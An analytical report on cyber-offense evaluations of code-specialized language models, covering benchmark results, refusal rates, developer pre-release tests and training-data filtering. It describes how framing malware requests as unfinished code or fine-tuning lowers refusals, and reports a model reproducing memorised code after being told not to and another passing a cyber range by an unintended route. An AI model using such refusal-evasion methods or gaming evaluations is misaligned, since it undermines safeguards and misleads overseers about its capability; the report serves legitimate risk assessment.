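Outside tests show that GLM-5.3 is more capable than its predecessor, but their results differ on how close it is to the frontier. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. In Anthropic's tests, however, GLM-5.3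 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, close to Mythos's 14%.

In separate tests, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reached correct answers by reproducing code from memory after it was explicitly told not to. Such answers make a model look better at working out an attack for itself than it is. Recalled code is still useful to an attacker whose target hasn't installed the fix for a known flaw, but much less useful for a flaw that nobody has described.

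The same habit could raise scores on CyberGym and ExploitBench, because both use flaws that are already public. Wang and colleagues checked four models from 2025 and found no significant difference in performance between flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended. That check doesn't cover GLM-5.3 or other recent models.

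## Writing malware: ability and refusal

A malware score depends both on whether the model agrees to help and on whether its code works:

share of requests that yield working malware = share answered × share of answers that work

Suppose one model answers 90% of requests for malware, and 20% of the programs it writes work. Another answers only 30% of requests, but 60% of its programs work. Both produce working malware for 18% of requests. But if a user found a way around the refusals, the second model could produce three times as much working malware as the first.

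In tests from 2023 and 2024, Code Llama gave more help with malicious requests than its general-purpose counterpart, Llama 2. Where the results allow a breakdown, about half of the difference came from fewer refusals and half from better code. Later studies of code models provide less evidence about the effects of specialization, because they either don't test a general-purpose counterpart or measure how closely the code resembles known attacks instead of what it does.

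### Code Llama and Llama 2 in CyberSecEval

In *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) gave seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks. There were 100 requests in each of ten categories from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Every model answered each request three times.

Software first identified refusals by searching for typical phrases. A Llama chat model then described how each remaining answer might help an attacker, and a Code Llama model judged whether it would. When the researchers checked 465 answers by hand, this automatic judge had 94% precision and 84% recall.

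By the judge's count, the models gave helpful answers to 52% of requests on average. The true figure was probably closer to 58%, because the judge missed more helpful answers than it wrongly flagged. (If 94% of the flagged answers were helpful, they made up 49% of all answers, and that 49% was only 84% of the helpful ones.)

The Code Llama models complied more often than the Llama 2 models, but the paper shows the rates only in charts and doesn't state the size of the gap. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that Code Llama was better able to do what was asked, and that it may also have received less safety training. Their main measure can't separate these explanations because it counts refusals and useless answers the same way. Nobody ran the code, so "helpful" means that the judge found the answer useful.

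The judge may have affected the gap. It used models from the same families as those it was grading, and the researchers reported its accuracy by type of attack but not by model. If it detected helpful answers from Code Llama more reliably than from Llama 2, the measured gap would be too wide.

CodeLlama-70b often refused harmless questions in the next version of the suite, which shows that code models don't always have lighter safety training.

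### Malware requests in the form of unfinished code

*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports results that can be used to separate a model's refusals from the quality of the code it writes. Its malware test, RedCode-Gen, has 160 requests, 20 in each of eight categories such as ransomware and rootkits (software that hides an intruder's presence). Each request gives the opening line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do, and the model has to write the rest.

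Six of the nine models refused at most 40% of the requests, although in earlier tests models had often refused plain-language requests for malware. The researchers think safety training covers requests in the form of code less thoroughly than plain-language ones.

GPT-4 graded each answer from 0 (a refusal) to 5 (a program with everything in the description). A compiler checked whether the code ran. The table gives the published refusal and success rates, and the success rate among answered requests, calculated from the other two.

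| Model | Refused | Successful, of all requests | Successful, of answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.9% | 16.9% | 44% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 40.0% | 40.0% | 67% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 30.6% | 49.4% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 11.3% | 49.4% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.1% | 46.3% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.5% | 0.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 13.8% | 65.0% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 19.4% | 69.4% | 86% |
| Claude Opus | 98.9% | 1.3% | too few answers |

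CodeLlama-7B succeeded on 64 of the 160 requests, 2.4 times as many as the related Llama-2-7B, which succeeded on 27. CodeLlama-7B answered 1.6 times as many requests (96 against 61), and its answers were 1.5 times as likely to succeed, so fewer refusals and better code contributed about equally to the difference.

The difference in quality is too large to be due to chance, making this one of the clearer results in favour of a code model over a related model. However, the two models answered different sets of requests, and those that only Code Llama answered may have been easier or harder than the rest. A model can also partly comply by leaving out the harmful part of a program, which would look like poor skill in these figures. Code counted as "successful" if GPT-4 approved of it, without anyone having to observe it do harm.

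The researchers also ran each model as an agent that could revise its code after seeing the compiler's output and a score from GPT-4, the judge. CodeLlama-7B hardly improved, reaching 42.0%, while Llama-2-7B reached 20.7%. The general-purpose Mistral-7B rose to 75.3% and stopped refusing, which put it ahead of both sizes of Code Llama. Some of the gains may reflect code written to raise that score.

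Training a model as an agent may make it less likely to refuse. In another part of RedCode, Guo and colleagues tested whether agents would run risky code. Of the four models they tried in the CodeAct agent framework, the two fine-tuned for agent work refused least. But those two were versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, and the other two were Code Llama models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fine-tuning.

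### What a correlation of 0.448 can support

Guo and his co-authors compared each model's RedCode-Gen score with its score on HumanEval, the set of short Python problems. They found a correlation of 0.448, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that such a relationship with the other can account for:

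r² = 0.448² ≈ 0.20

Differences in ordinary coding skill therefore account for about a fifth of the variation in the malware scores. This estimate is uncertain because the comparison covers only nine models. The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of this size across nine cases runs from about −0.3 to 0.86, so the data are consistent with either a strong relationship or none.

Refusals account for some of the remaining variation. Claude Opus wrote code well but refused almost every request, so its malware score was close to zero. Cases like this weaken the correlation, so the ability to write malware may be more closely tied to coding skill than the measured correlation of 0.448. But even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that specialization matters, since the two models with the highest malware scores, GPT-4o and GPT-4, are general-purpose models.

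Few of the programs triggered antivirus tools. The researchers submitted them to VirusTotal, which checks files with many companies' scanners. The scanners flagged the highest share, nine of 160 (5.6%), for GPT-4 running as an agent, and none for CodeLlama-7B or Llama-2-7B.

Guo and his co-authors interpret the low detection rates as a sign that model-written malware is much less malicious than malware written by people. That may be true, but scanners mostly recognize known malware, so the rates are weak evidence about the models' ability either way.

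### Very small models

Running the code is a better test of ability. In *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026) ran code from seven open models of 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether malware could carry its own language model instead of calling a larger one over the internet.

The models wrote programs for two tasks an attacker might carry out after breaking into a computer: listing the files in its folders and creating a backdoor, a hidden way back in. They wrote each program in Python and in Lua, a less common language with fewer examples in training data. The researchers ran the programs in a sandbox. A refusal would count as a failure, as broken code does. The table shows pass@5 with the simplest description of each task.

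| Model | File listing, Python | File listing, Lua | Backdoor, Python | Backdoor, Lua |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 72% | 30% | 5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 81% | 0% | 19% | 0% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models under 300M | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Smaller models were less able, but the decline was not steady. The three largest models were statistically indistinguishable at listing files in Python, while every model below 300 million parameters failed completely. In Lua, only the largest model had any success.

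These results depended heavily on how the researchers described the tasks. Under the most favourable conditions, the largest model's pass@5 was above 99% on both tasks in both languages, but no smaller model became reliable across the tasks and languages. Hortea and colleagues conclude that models of this size are not yet dependable enough to replace the handwritten parts of malware.

Listing files is an ordinary programming task that any backup program performs, so the study partly measures general coding ability. Code training therefore plausibly helps at this scale, but the study doesn't test this because it includes no general Qwen2.5 model of the same size, and SmolLM2, a general model, is smaller than either coder.

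### Code that resembles an attack

Another group of studies trained code models on attack code. Liguori, Marescalco and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Words*, collected 1,127 offensive commands in PowerShell, the scripting language built into Windows, and paired each with an English description. They fine-tuned three small code models on 80% of these pairs and tested them on 10%, about 113 commands. For comparison, they gave the same descriptions to ChatGPT 3.5 without fine-tuning it.

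| Measure | CodeT5+ | CodeGPT | CodeGen | ChatGPT 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the reference text | 50% | 50% | 49% | 34% |
| Commands free of syntax errors | 91% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Match in effects on the computer (F1) | 88% | 88% | 88% | 83% |

The similarity score in the first row depends on how many character changes it would take to turn the model's command into the reference command, not on whether the command works. In PowerShell, "copy" and "Copy-Item" do the same thing but look different, so a correct answer can lose points. A command with one wrong letter in a file name fails but still gets nearly full marks.

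For the last row, the researchers ran each command on a virtual Windows computer and compared the system events it caused with those from the reference command. On this measure, the fine-tuned models' lead shrank from about 15 points to about five. The measure may still overstate how closely the commands match, because starting PowerShell probably causes some of the same events whatever the command does.

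Liguori and colleagues write that their models beat ChatGPT on all measures, but ChatGPT made fewer syntax errors than CodeT5+. The models' lead also comes more from training on attack code than from a coding background. Before fine-tuning, the three code models tended to write Python instead of PowerShell and scored close to zero on similarity.

*Towards Automated Pentesting with Large Language Models* (Bessa, Claro and colleagues, 2026) used the same commands to compare two related models after fine-tuning, the general Qwen2.5-7B and the code-specialized Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The code model scored higher on every similarity measure. This suggests that prior training on code helps a model learn to imitate attack code, but the models differed in other ways too. The team chose the length of training separately for each one and used a version of the code model that already followed instructions.

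The same team then tested whether the code worked in a ten-step simulated attack on a Windows computer, but left out the general Qwen model. A version of the coder fine-tuned on about twice as many commands did well, and so did ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT 3.5 had scored far lower on similarity. This result is consistent with Bessa and colleagues' caveat that valid syntax and similar text don't guarantee that a command achieves its purpose. The fine-tuned models may have scored higher on similarity largely because they had learned the dataset's style.

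Refusals came into this test too. The researchers noted that the fine-tuned coder, unlike ChatGPT, produced its commands without resistance from safety training.

### How far refusal rates can be compared

Refusal rates collected from different papers do not reliably show whether code models refuse less. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviewed thirteen public collections of malicious requests, including the CyberSecEval suites and RedCode, and concluded that their refusal rates are not comparable. The collections contain between 100 and 12,662 requests and define malware differently. None reports how often independent raters agreed on what counted as a refusal.

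Refusal rates vary widely. According to the review, well-aligned models refused nearly all the plain requests in AdvBench, a general collection of harmful requests. In MalwareBench, 29 models refused an average of 61% of plain requests and 40% of the same requests when disguised. In RMCBench, 11 models refused 40% of requests made in ordinary language but only 12% of those that came with existing code.

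Refusal rates vary partly because some requests ask for a program and others for an explanation. The review cites its authors' unpublished work on thirteen code-specialized models, all of which refused requests for code less often than requests for knowledge. The difference ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points.

The same model can therefore have different refusal rates on collections with different mixes of requests. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests for knowledge and 50% of requests for code. It would refuse about 84% of the requests in AdvBench, where 129 of the 520 ask for code, and about 50% of those in RMCBench, where almost all do. If one paper tested a general model on AdvBench and another tested a code model on RMCBench, the code model would look far less safe even if the two models behaved identically. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) objects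 to reporting a single refusal rate for the same reason.

In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) had five language models label 6,675 requests from eight collections as asking for either code or knowledge. The majority label was code for 4,748 requests and knowledge for 1,923. An earlier panel of different models had given the same label to 94% of the requests that both panels sorted, so the distinction seems reliable. Young and Moody argue that code models should refuse malicious requests more readily than general models, because a code model's answer can be a working weapon, but they say researchers can't yet tell whether code models do. Their collection would allow a fair comparison of sibling code and general models, but the paper doesn't test how models respond to the requests.

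Even a fair comparison of refusals would not measure ability. JAWS-Bench, one of the collections in the review, scores refusal and ability separately. Seven models tested inside a coding harness accepted 61% of its malicious requests on average, but only 27% of the requests led to code that ran from start to finish.

Further training can also change how often a model refuses without changing how well it programs. The paper introducing MOCHA, another collection, reports that fine-tuning models on examples of malicious requests raised refusal rates by up to 36% while preserving scores on ordinary coding tests. Fine-tuning can also lower refusal rates, as it did with the PowerShell coder.

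## What developers of open code models tested before release

Meta tested two of its open-weight code models for misuse before releasing them. In 2023 it mainly tested whether Code Llama would help with malicious requests, and in 2025 it tested whether Code World Model could carry out attacks. Meta concluded that Code World Model added no serious risk beyond that of open models already available. The results broadly support this conclusion for the model as released, but they provide little evidence about what the model could do if an attacker retrained it. By late 2026, some Chinese developers had begun removing hacking material from their models' training data.

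### Code Llama's red-teaming

In red-teaming, people deliberately try to get harmful output from a model. Rozière and colleagues describe three such exercises with 25 Meta employees, including specialists in malware development and offensive security. They tested the Instruct version, so the results don't carry over to the base model.

The red-teamers looked closely at requests that could have a harmless or harmful purpose. Code Llama refused to write ransomware, for example, but agreed to write a script for encrypting a user's files, which also has legitimate uses. Stricter refusals can't fully solve this problem, because the request doesn't show what the user intends to do with the code.

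The researchers then compared Code Llama with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo). They selected requests that the red-teamers had written to obtain malicious code, some slightly disguised, and scored both models' answers with Llama 2's safety reward model, which predicts how safe human raters would judge an answer to be. Code Llama's answers tended to score as safer, and Rozière and colleagues conclude that it was the safer model.

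These scores reflect tone and compliance rather than skill, because the reward model doesn't run any code and a polite refusal scores well. The choice of scorer may also have favoured Code Llama, because Meta had fine-tuned the Instruct version on Llama 2 safety data, which included answers that a reward model had selected. ChatGPT had no such link to the scorer.

The later RedCode test gave the opposite ranking from Meta's, with GPT-3.5 refusing more than twice as often as the smallest Code Llama. RedCode's requests took the form of unfinished code, which may explain the difference. Meta's result clearly doesn't hold for every kind of request.

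Some of the red-teamers doubted that a model's ability to write malicious code mattered much. One argued that attackers can already find malware on public websites and hacking forums, and that writing code is not usually what holds them back. This expert thought that even an advanced model would be of little use to a skilled malware developer, and that defenders would easily catch its code if someone used it unchanged. Another agreed that "producing source code isn't the actual gap" but worried that a model could guide unskilled attackers through repeated attempts at a harmful script.

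These are the opinions of a few Meta employees about the models of 2023. If they are right, the number of malicious programs a model will write is a poor measure of the danger it poses. A better test would have the model carry out other parts of an attack, such as breaking into a computer.

### Code World Model against three open models

Meta tested the offensive cyber capability of Code World Model (CWM), which has 32 billion parameters, before releasing it. According to *CWM* (2025), Meta trained the model on records of programs running and agents working in containers, then used reinforcement learning on coding, mathematics and software engineering tasks. This training should make CWM better at cyberattacks if practice at running and repairing software carries over to attacking it.

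Meta's safety framework names two catastrophic cyber outcomes: the automated takeover of a well-protected company network, and the automated discovery and exploitation of critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them. For the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Meta tested CWM for skills that these attacks would require and compared it with the code-specialized Qwen3-Coder and two general models, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

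| Test | CWM | Qwen3-Coder | Llama 4 Maverick | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-cyber, correct answers | 63.6% | 69.0% | 70.5% | 61.4% |
| Cybench, challenges solved (of 40) | 10 | 10 | 7 | 11 |
| Hack The Box, machines taken over (of 10) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hack The Box, average share of steps completed | 41.0% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 41.9% |
| Private exploit tasks solved (of 12) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

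WMDP-cyber is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help an attacker. Of the four models, Llama 4 Maverick scored highest on it but solved the fewest Cybench contest challenges, while gpt-oss-120b scored lowest and solved the most. Among these models, at least, security knowledge poorly predicted practical skill.

In the other tests, each model worked as an agent with a Linux command line and Python. It had ten attempts of up to 15 minutes at each task and needed to succeed only once. On Cybench, CWM solved seven of the 14 easy challenges but only three of the 26 harder ones. The general model gpt-oss-120b sometimes described a strategy without carrying it out. Meta's team thinks this may be a mild form of refusal. If so, the model's score understates its ability.

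Hack The Box is a website where people practise breaking into virtual machines. Meta's team told the agents what types of vulnerability these machines had and which steps to complete. When an agent failed a step, the team supplied the correct result so that the agent could try the next one. Even with this help, none of the models fully compromised a machine.

Meta's 12 exploit tasks were unpublished, so the models are unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. Most required the agent to exploit a compiled program to run its own code on a remote computer. The models solved only easy tasks. They struggled with exploits that took several steps, and they often guessed when they could have used a debugger. The guessing is surprising in the two code models, because debugging is one of the most obvious skills that programming and exploitation share.

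The two code models did no better overall than the two general ones, but the four differ greatly in size. CWM and Qwen3-Coder solved the same number of Cybench challenges. Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion parameters, 15 times as many as CWM, though it uses only about 35 billion at a time. The comparison also doesn't include a closely related general model for either code model.

Meta's page for the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* is dated 24 September 2025. One copy of the report carries the date May 2026, but it cites web pages that the team consulted on 18 September 2025. All three comparison models had come out earlier in 2025, so they were a reasonable baseline at the time, though they would have been a poor one in May 2026.

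### Why Qwen3-Coder has two Cybench scores

Qwen3-Coder solved 25% of Cybench challenges in Meta's tests but only 10% in tests by Zhuo and colleagues, probably mainly because Meta's score allows more attempts. Meta reports pass@10, while Zhuo and colleagues report pass@1, which they measured by running each challenge three times.

If every challenge had the same 10% chance of success at each attempt, ten attempts would solve far more than 25% of them:

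1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Real challenges differ in difficulty, though. Suppose Qwen3-Coder has a 40% chance per attempt of solving each of 10 challenges and no chance of solving the other 30. Its pass@1 would be 10%, and its pass@10 would be just under 25%. The two published scores are therefore compatible, and extra attempts mostly help with challenges the model can already solve some of the time.

The tests also used different harnesses and limits, and possibly different sizes of Qwen3-Coder. Neither score is wrong, but comparing CWM's 25% with Qwen3-Coder's 10% from the other test would make CWM look much stronger, even though the two models tied under the same conditions.

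### Judging risk against models already public

Meta justified releasing CWM by arguing that attackers could already download models that were about as capable or better, and it repeats this in the model card, the description published with the weights. CWM did not get the top score on any test, except for one on which all four models scored zero.

Benchmarks often understate what a model can do, but a relative test can still rank models correctly if it understates them all about equally. It's unclear whether Meta's tests treated the models equally. In one biology test, Meta's team let CWM use the tool format recommended for it, whereas the published instructions for the cyber tests required a custom format from every model. The team adapted its prompts to each model, but CWM might still have done better with its usual format.

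The tests were also too small to detect modest differences. One success in 12 exploit tasks is compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to almost 40%. This limitation matters more if other developers follow the same rule, because each released model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Increases too small for the tests to detect could then add up to a large one.

A model's size also affects its risk. If two models are equally capable, the smaller one needs less hardware, so more people can run it. Comparing only their scores does not show this difference.

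Meta's team chose the 15-minute limit because successful attempts usually finished well before then and extra time added almost nothing. The limit is reasonable for these models in this simple agent. But the team acknowledges that the basic tools may have hidden some of the models' ability, and an agent with better tools might use more time.

The most serious gap is that Meta didn't test a version of CWM fine-tuned for attack. Its team assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This assumption doesn't suit an open-weight model, because one expert can retrain it and publish the result for everyone else. The team says it intends to add such tests in future. OpenAI had already run them on gpt-oss-120b, one of the models in the comparison.

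Fine-tuning can affect scores more than the choice of model does. In August 2025, a month before Meta published its results, Zhuo and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on solved challenges raised the single-attempt Cybench score of Qwen3-32B, a general model of CWM's size, from 5% to 17.5%. That is a gain of five challenges, one more than the gap between the best and worst models in Meta's comparison.

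An attacker could retrain the comparison models too, so CWM's place in the ranking might not change. The claim that CWM added little to the existing risk is therefore probably right. But the tests don't show how dangerous any of the four models could become after retraining.

### Missing tests of other code models

Some of the safety work that other developers have published on code models doesn't measure attack skill. BigCode scanned StarCoder 2's training data for malware, and Alibaba ran security tests on Qwen3-Coder-Next that left out exploitation and contest challenges.

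The Cybench scores for Qwen3-Coder come from Meta and from Zhuo and colleagues, who published them after Alibaba released the model. If outside tests reveal a dangerous skill after an open-weight release, the developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

Few Chinese AI models appear to have published safety-test results. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report, cites an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies. Safety-test results had been published for only 3.6%, or about 31 models. The figure covers all kinds of models, not just code models, and a company may have tested a model without publishing the results.

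### Chinese developers remove hacking skills

In November 2026, the Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson wrote that recent models from the leading Chinese developers Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI had become weaker at cyber offense and stronger at defense. Alibaba also withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, so users couldn't download or modify the full version. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, after reviewing the model's security and warning organizations about vulnerabilities.

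These accounts cover general-purpose flagship models. Ding and Anderson don't mention Qwen-Coder or any other code-specialized model, so it is unclear whether Alibaba treats its coding models the same way.

Ding and Anderson link the reductions to a government proposal. Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry published the draft on 16 October. The draft would ban exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, and might restrict the use abroad of models considered world-leading. A company that wants foreign users would have a commercial reason to weaken its model's hacking ability. But Moonshot announced its reductions only about a week after the draft appeared, so it must have started them earlier.

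Moonshot also had a recent warning about its previous model, Kimi K3. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits in the joint British and American tests, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

Moonshot's work on Kimi K3.1 Pro provides useful evidence about where attack skill comes from. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement-learning tasks while keeping general coding skills. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these removals.

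The filtered model's failure rate was 19.0%, twice the other version's 9.5%, but it kept about nine-tenths of that version's score and still beat its predecessor. This would fit if much of a model's attack skill comes from general coding and reasoning. Alternatively, the filter may have missed a lot of relevant material. It probably missed some, because ordinary code and bug fixes also teach security. The loss could also be larger than the scores suggest if the test was easy, since both versions might solve most of the simple tasks. To separate these explanations, Moonshot would also have to vary the amount of ordinary coding data.

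Tencent tried to remove offensive skills from its Hy4 model, released on 4 November, while keeping defensive ones. It filtered out material on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. In a longer version of the same Reuters story, Sunil and Baptista add that Tencent kept training on identifying and fixing software flaws. Attackers also need to identify flaws, so the separation is imperfect. Tencent's security specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping users break into software, and the company promised to publish a report on its safety tests when it released the weights.

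Filtering the training data may protect a model longer than training it to refuse, because a user who removes the refusals still has a model that was not trained on the filtered material. But the user can add that material through fine-tuning, as the experiments with contest solutions showed. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that filtering balances cost and effectiveness well but that no current method can eliminate the risk.

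Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Like Meta's rule for CWM, this standard is relative to existing models, but it may be looser. Meta compared CWM with other open models. If Moonshot's frontier includes closed models, the company could release weights that match the best of them, even if no open model had come close.

In December 2026, DeepSeek published a related framework that sets conditions for future releases, including limits on opening a model's weights (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026). According to Actualno, DeepSeek may withhold the weights of a model at or beyond the frontier in a particular area of risk, such as cybercrime, unless its internal analysis finds a margin of safety. A small code model would probably fall below that threshold when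 tested as released, even if fine-tuning could make it much better at cyberattacks.

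## OpenAI's Codex models from 2021 to 2026

In 2021, OpenAI's first Codex model was worse at finding vulnerabilities than simple scanning software. By February 2026, OpenAI could no longer rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex was able to automate serious cyberattacks. Specialization in code probably explains only part of this progress, because OpenAI's general-purpose models improved at a similar pace.

### The first Codex

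OpenAI made the first Codex by further training models from its general GPT-3 family on Python code from GitHub. On HumanEval's short Python problems, the 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% on the first attempt, while a GPT model of the same size solved none. On security tasks, OpenAI's researchers mostly compared Codex with conventional security tools, although comparing it with the GPT model would have been a good test of what code training adds.

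*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* concluded in its security appendix that Codex models "do not differentially enable offensive cybersecurity capabilities" because they were no more efficient or effective than conventional tools. An attacker who already had those tools would therefore gain little from Codex. Codex may still have been better at attack than GPT-3, since the comparison was with conventional tools.

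The researchers compared Codex's ability to find vulnerabilities with that of static analysis tools, which search source code for known kinds of mistake without running it. Codex did worse than even rudimentary tools, and the researchers found no case in which it gave better or more efficient results. Static analysis tools are good at finding simple flaws but often miss those that depend on a program's purpose, such as letting one customer see another's records. The researchers expected sufficiently capable models to excel at finding such flaws.

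Codex was also poor at writing complete malicious programs, though it could write parts of them. For example, it easily produced code to encrypt the files in a folder, which backup software does too. The researchers saw a possible exception to their overall judgement in malware that keeps changing its form to avoid detection. A more capable successor might help attackers make such malware, because Codex can write many different programs that do the same job.

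The appendix directly compares code models with general language models on only one attack task, writing the cover stories used in phishing, which means tricking people with deceptive messages. It states that models trained on source code "offered no advantages over conventional language models", but this applies only to the cover stories, which involve no code. The researchers explained that writing such stories and writing code are fundamentally different. The appendix gives no scores for any of its attack tests, so it doesn't show how far Codex was from being useful.

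### Codex models as agents

The Codex models of 2025 and 2026 are agents. OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex in September 2025. According to the company's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), the model is a version of GPT-5 trained with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, including running tests repeatedly until they passed. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards, published with the model. Later Codex models included GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, GPT-5.2-Codex in December and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

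OpenAI's cards for those three models use the same three security tests. The first is a set of professional-level contest challenges, scored by pass@12. In the second, CVE-Bench, the model must find and exploit real flaws in web applications. OpenAI gives it neither a description of the flaw nor the application's source code, so skill at reading code helps less than in many other tests. The third is a cyber range, a group of simulated networks where the model must carry out an attack from start to finish. The model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts.

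The table gives the code model's score first, then the score of the general model from the same generation. A dash means that no number appears in the text of these three cards or OpenAI's related announcements.

| Code model / general model | Contests | CVE-Bench | Cyber-range scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex / GPT-5 | – / 27% | – / – | 2 of 4 / 0 of 4 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max / GPT-5.1 | 76% / – | – / – | 4 of 4 / 1 of 4 |
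| GPT-5.2-Codex / GPT-5.2 | 67.4% / 67.7% | 87% / – | 8 of 11 / 7 of 11 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex / no counterpart | 77.6% | 90% | 12 of 15 |

OpenAI kept adding cyber-range scenarios, so those scores are comparable only within a row. The first two rows count only the four scenarios that OpenAI ran on all four models.

The contest scores in the first two rows also seem to be on a different scale from those in the last two. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5.2-Codex as the company's strongest model yet on the contest test, which puts it ahead of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But a later announcement lists GPT-5.2-Codex at 67.4%, below the older model's 76%, so the two scores can't be directly comparable. The 67.4% was probably measured with fewer attempts per challenge.

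A difference in the number of attempts would also explain a disagreement about GPT-5.3-Codex. The announcement puts it ten points ahead of GPT-5.2-Codex on contests, while OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the two models match at pass@12. Both results could be right if the newer model solves much the same challenges in fewer attempts.

### From 27% to 76% in three months

The largest published jump came in 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that contest scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The increase can't be attributed to specialization alone, because GPT-5 is a general model and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a code model, but they also differ in other ways that matter at least as much.

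OpenAI built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on an updated reasoning model trained on agent tasks in mathematics, research and medicine as well as software, according to its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025). The new model was also OpenAI's first trained to use compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the output of security tools fills it quickly. With compaction, the model condenses its work so far and continues in a fresh window.

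OpenAI let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to ten context windows in the security tests. The company says the model's better handling of long tasks is one of the main causes of its higher security scores. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) also reports that OpenAI linked the rise to models working on their own for longer. OpenAI's post doesn't give the reasoning setting for either model, so the amount of reasoning may have differed too.

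An outside test supports this explanation. Irregular gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 41 challenges but did not make full use of compaction. The model solved 26, but none of the six hard ones. GPT-5 had solved 29, including one hard one. If coding practice had made the newer model much better at hacking, it should have done better than GPT-5 here. But Irregular had little time to experiment with compaction, and its challenges differ from OpenAI's, so the test doesn't show how many of the 49 points came from longer sessions.

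The first row of the table is better evidence for specialization. GPT-5-Codex passed two scenarios that GPT-5 failed, and it is a version of the same model with extra coding practice. It also came out before OpenAI began training models directly to find vulnerabilities. But two scenarios are very few, and the scoring rule exaggerates small differences. A model with a 4% chance of success per attempt would pass a scenario about half the time:

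1 − 0.96¹⁶ ≈ 0.48

Two equally skilled models could therefore easily get different results.

### GPT-5.2 with and without extra coding training

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex are the most closely matched pair of general and code models. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2-Codex as a version of GPT-5.2 further optimized for coding as an agent, and advertised "significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities" when it released the model in December 2025. Two months later, OpenAI published contest scores for both models at the same high reasoning setting. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 67.4% and GPT-5.2 scored 67.7%.

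On the cyber range, GPT-5.2-Codex passed one more scenario than GPT-5.2, but it used an attack route that the designers hadn't intended and that OpenAI later closed. Both models failed the same three other scenarios, two of which the older code model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had passed. The results of GPT-5.2-Codex thus looked more like those of GPT-5.2 than those of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which suggests that the base model mattered more than the coding specialization.

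Irregular's tests favour the general model. The table shows average success rates from the GPT-5.3-Codex card.

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on simulated networks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Evading defences | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.2 was best or tied for best in every category. Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex harness and apparently ran GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex in its own harness, which may have put GPT-5.2-Codex at a disadvantage. In an earlier Irregular test with a different setup, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 79% on network attacks, not 68%. That 11-point difference is larger than the gaps between the three models in the other two categories.

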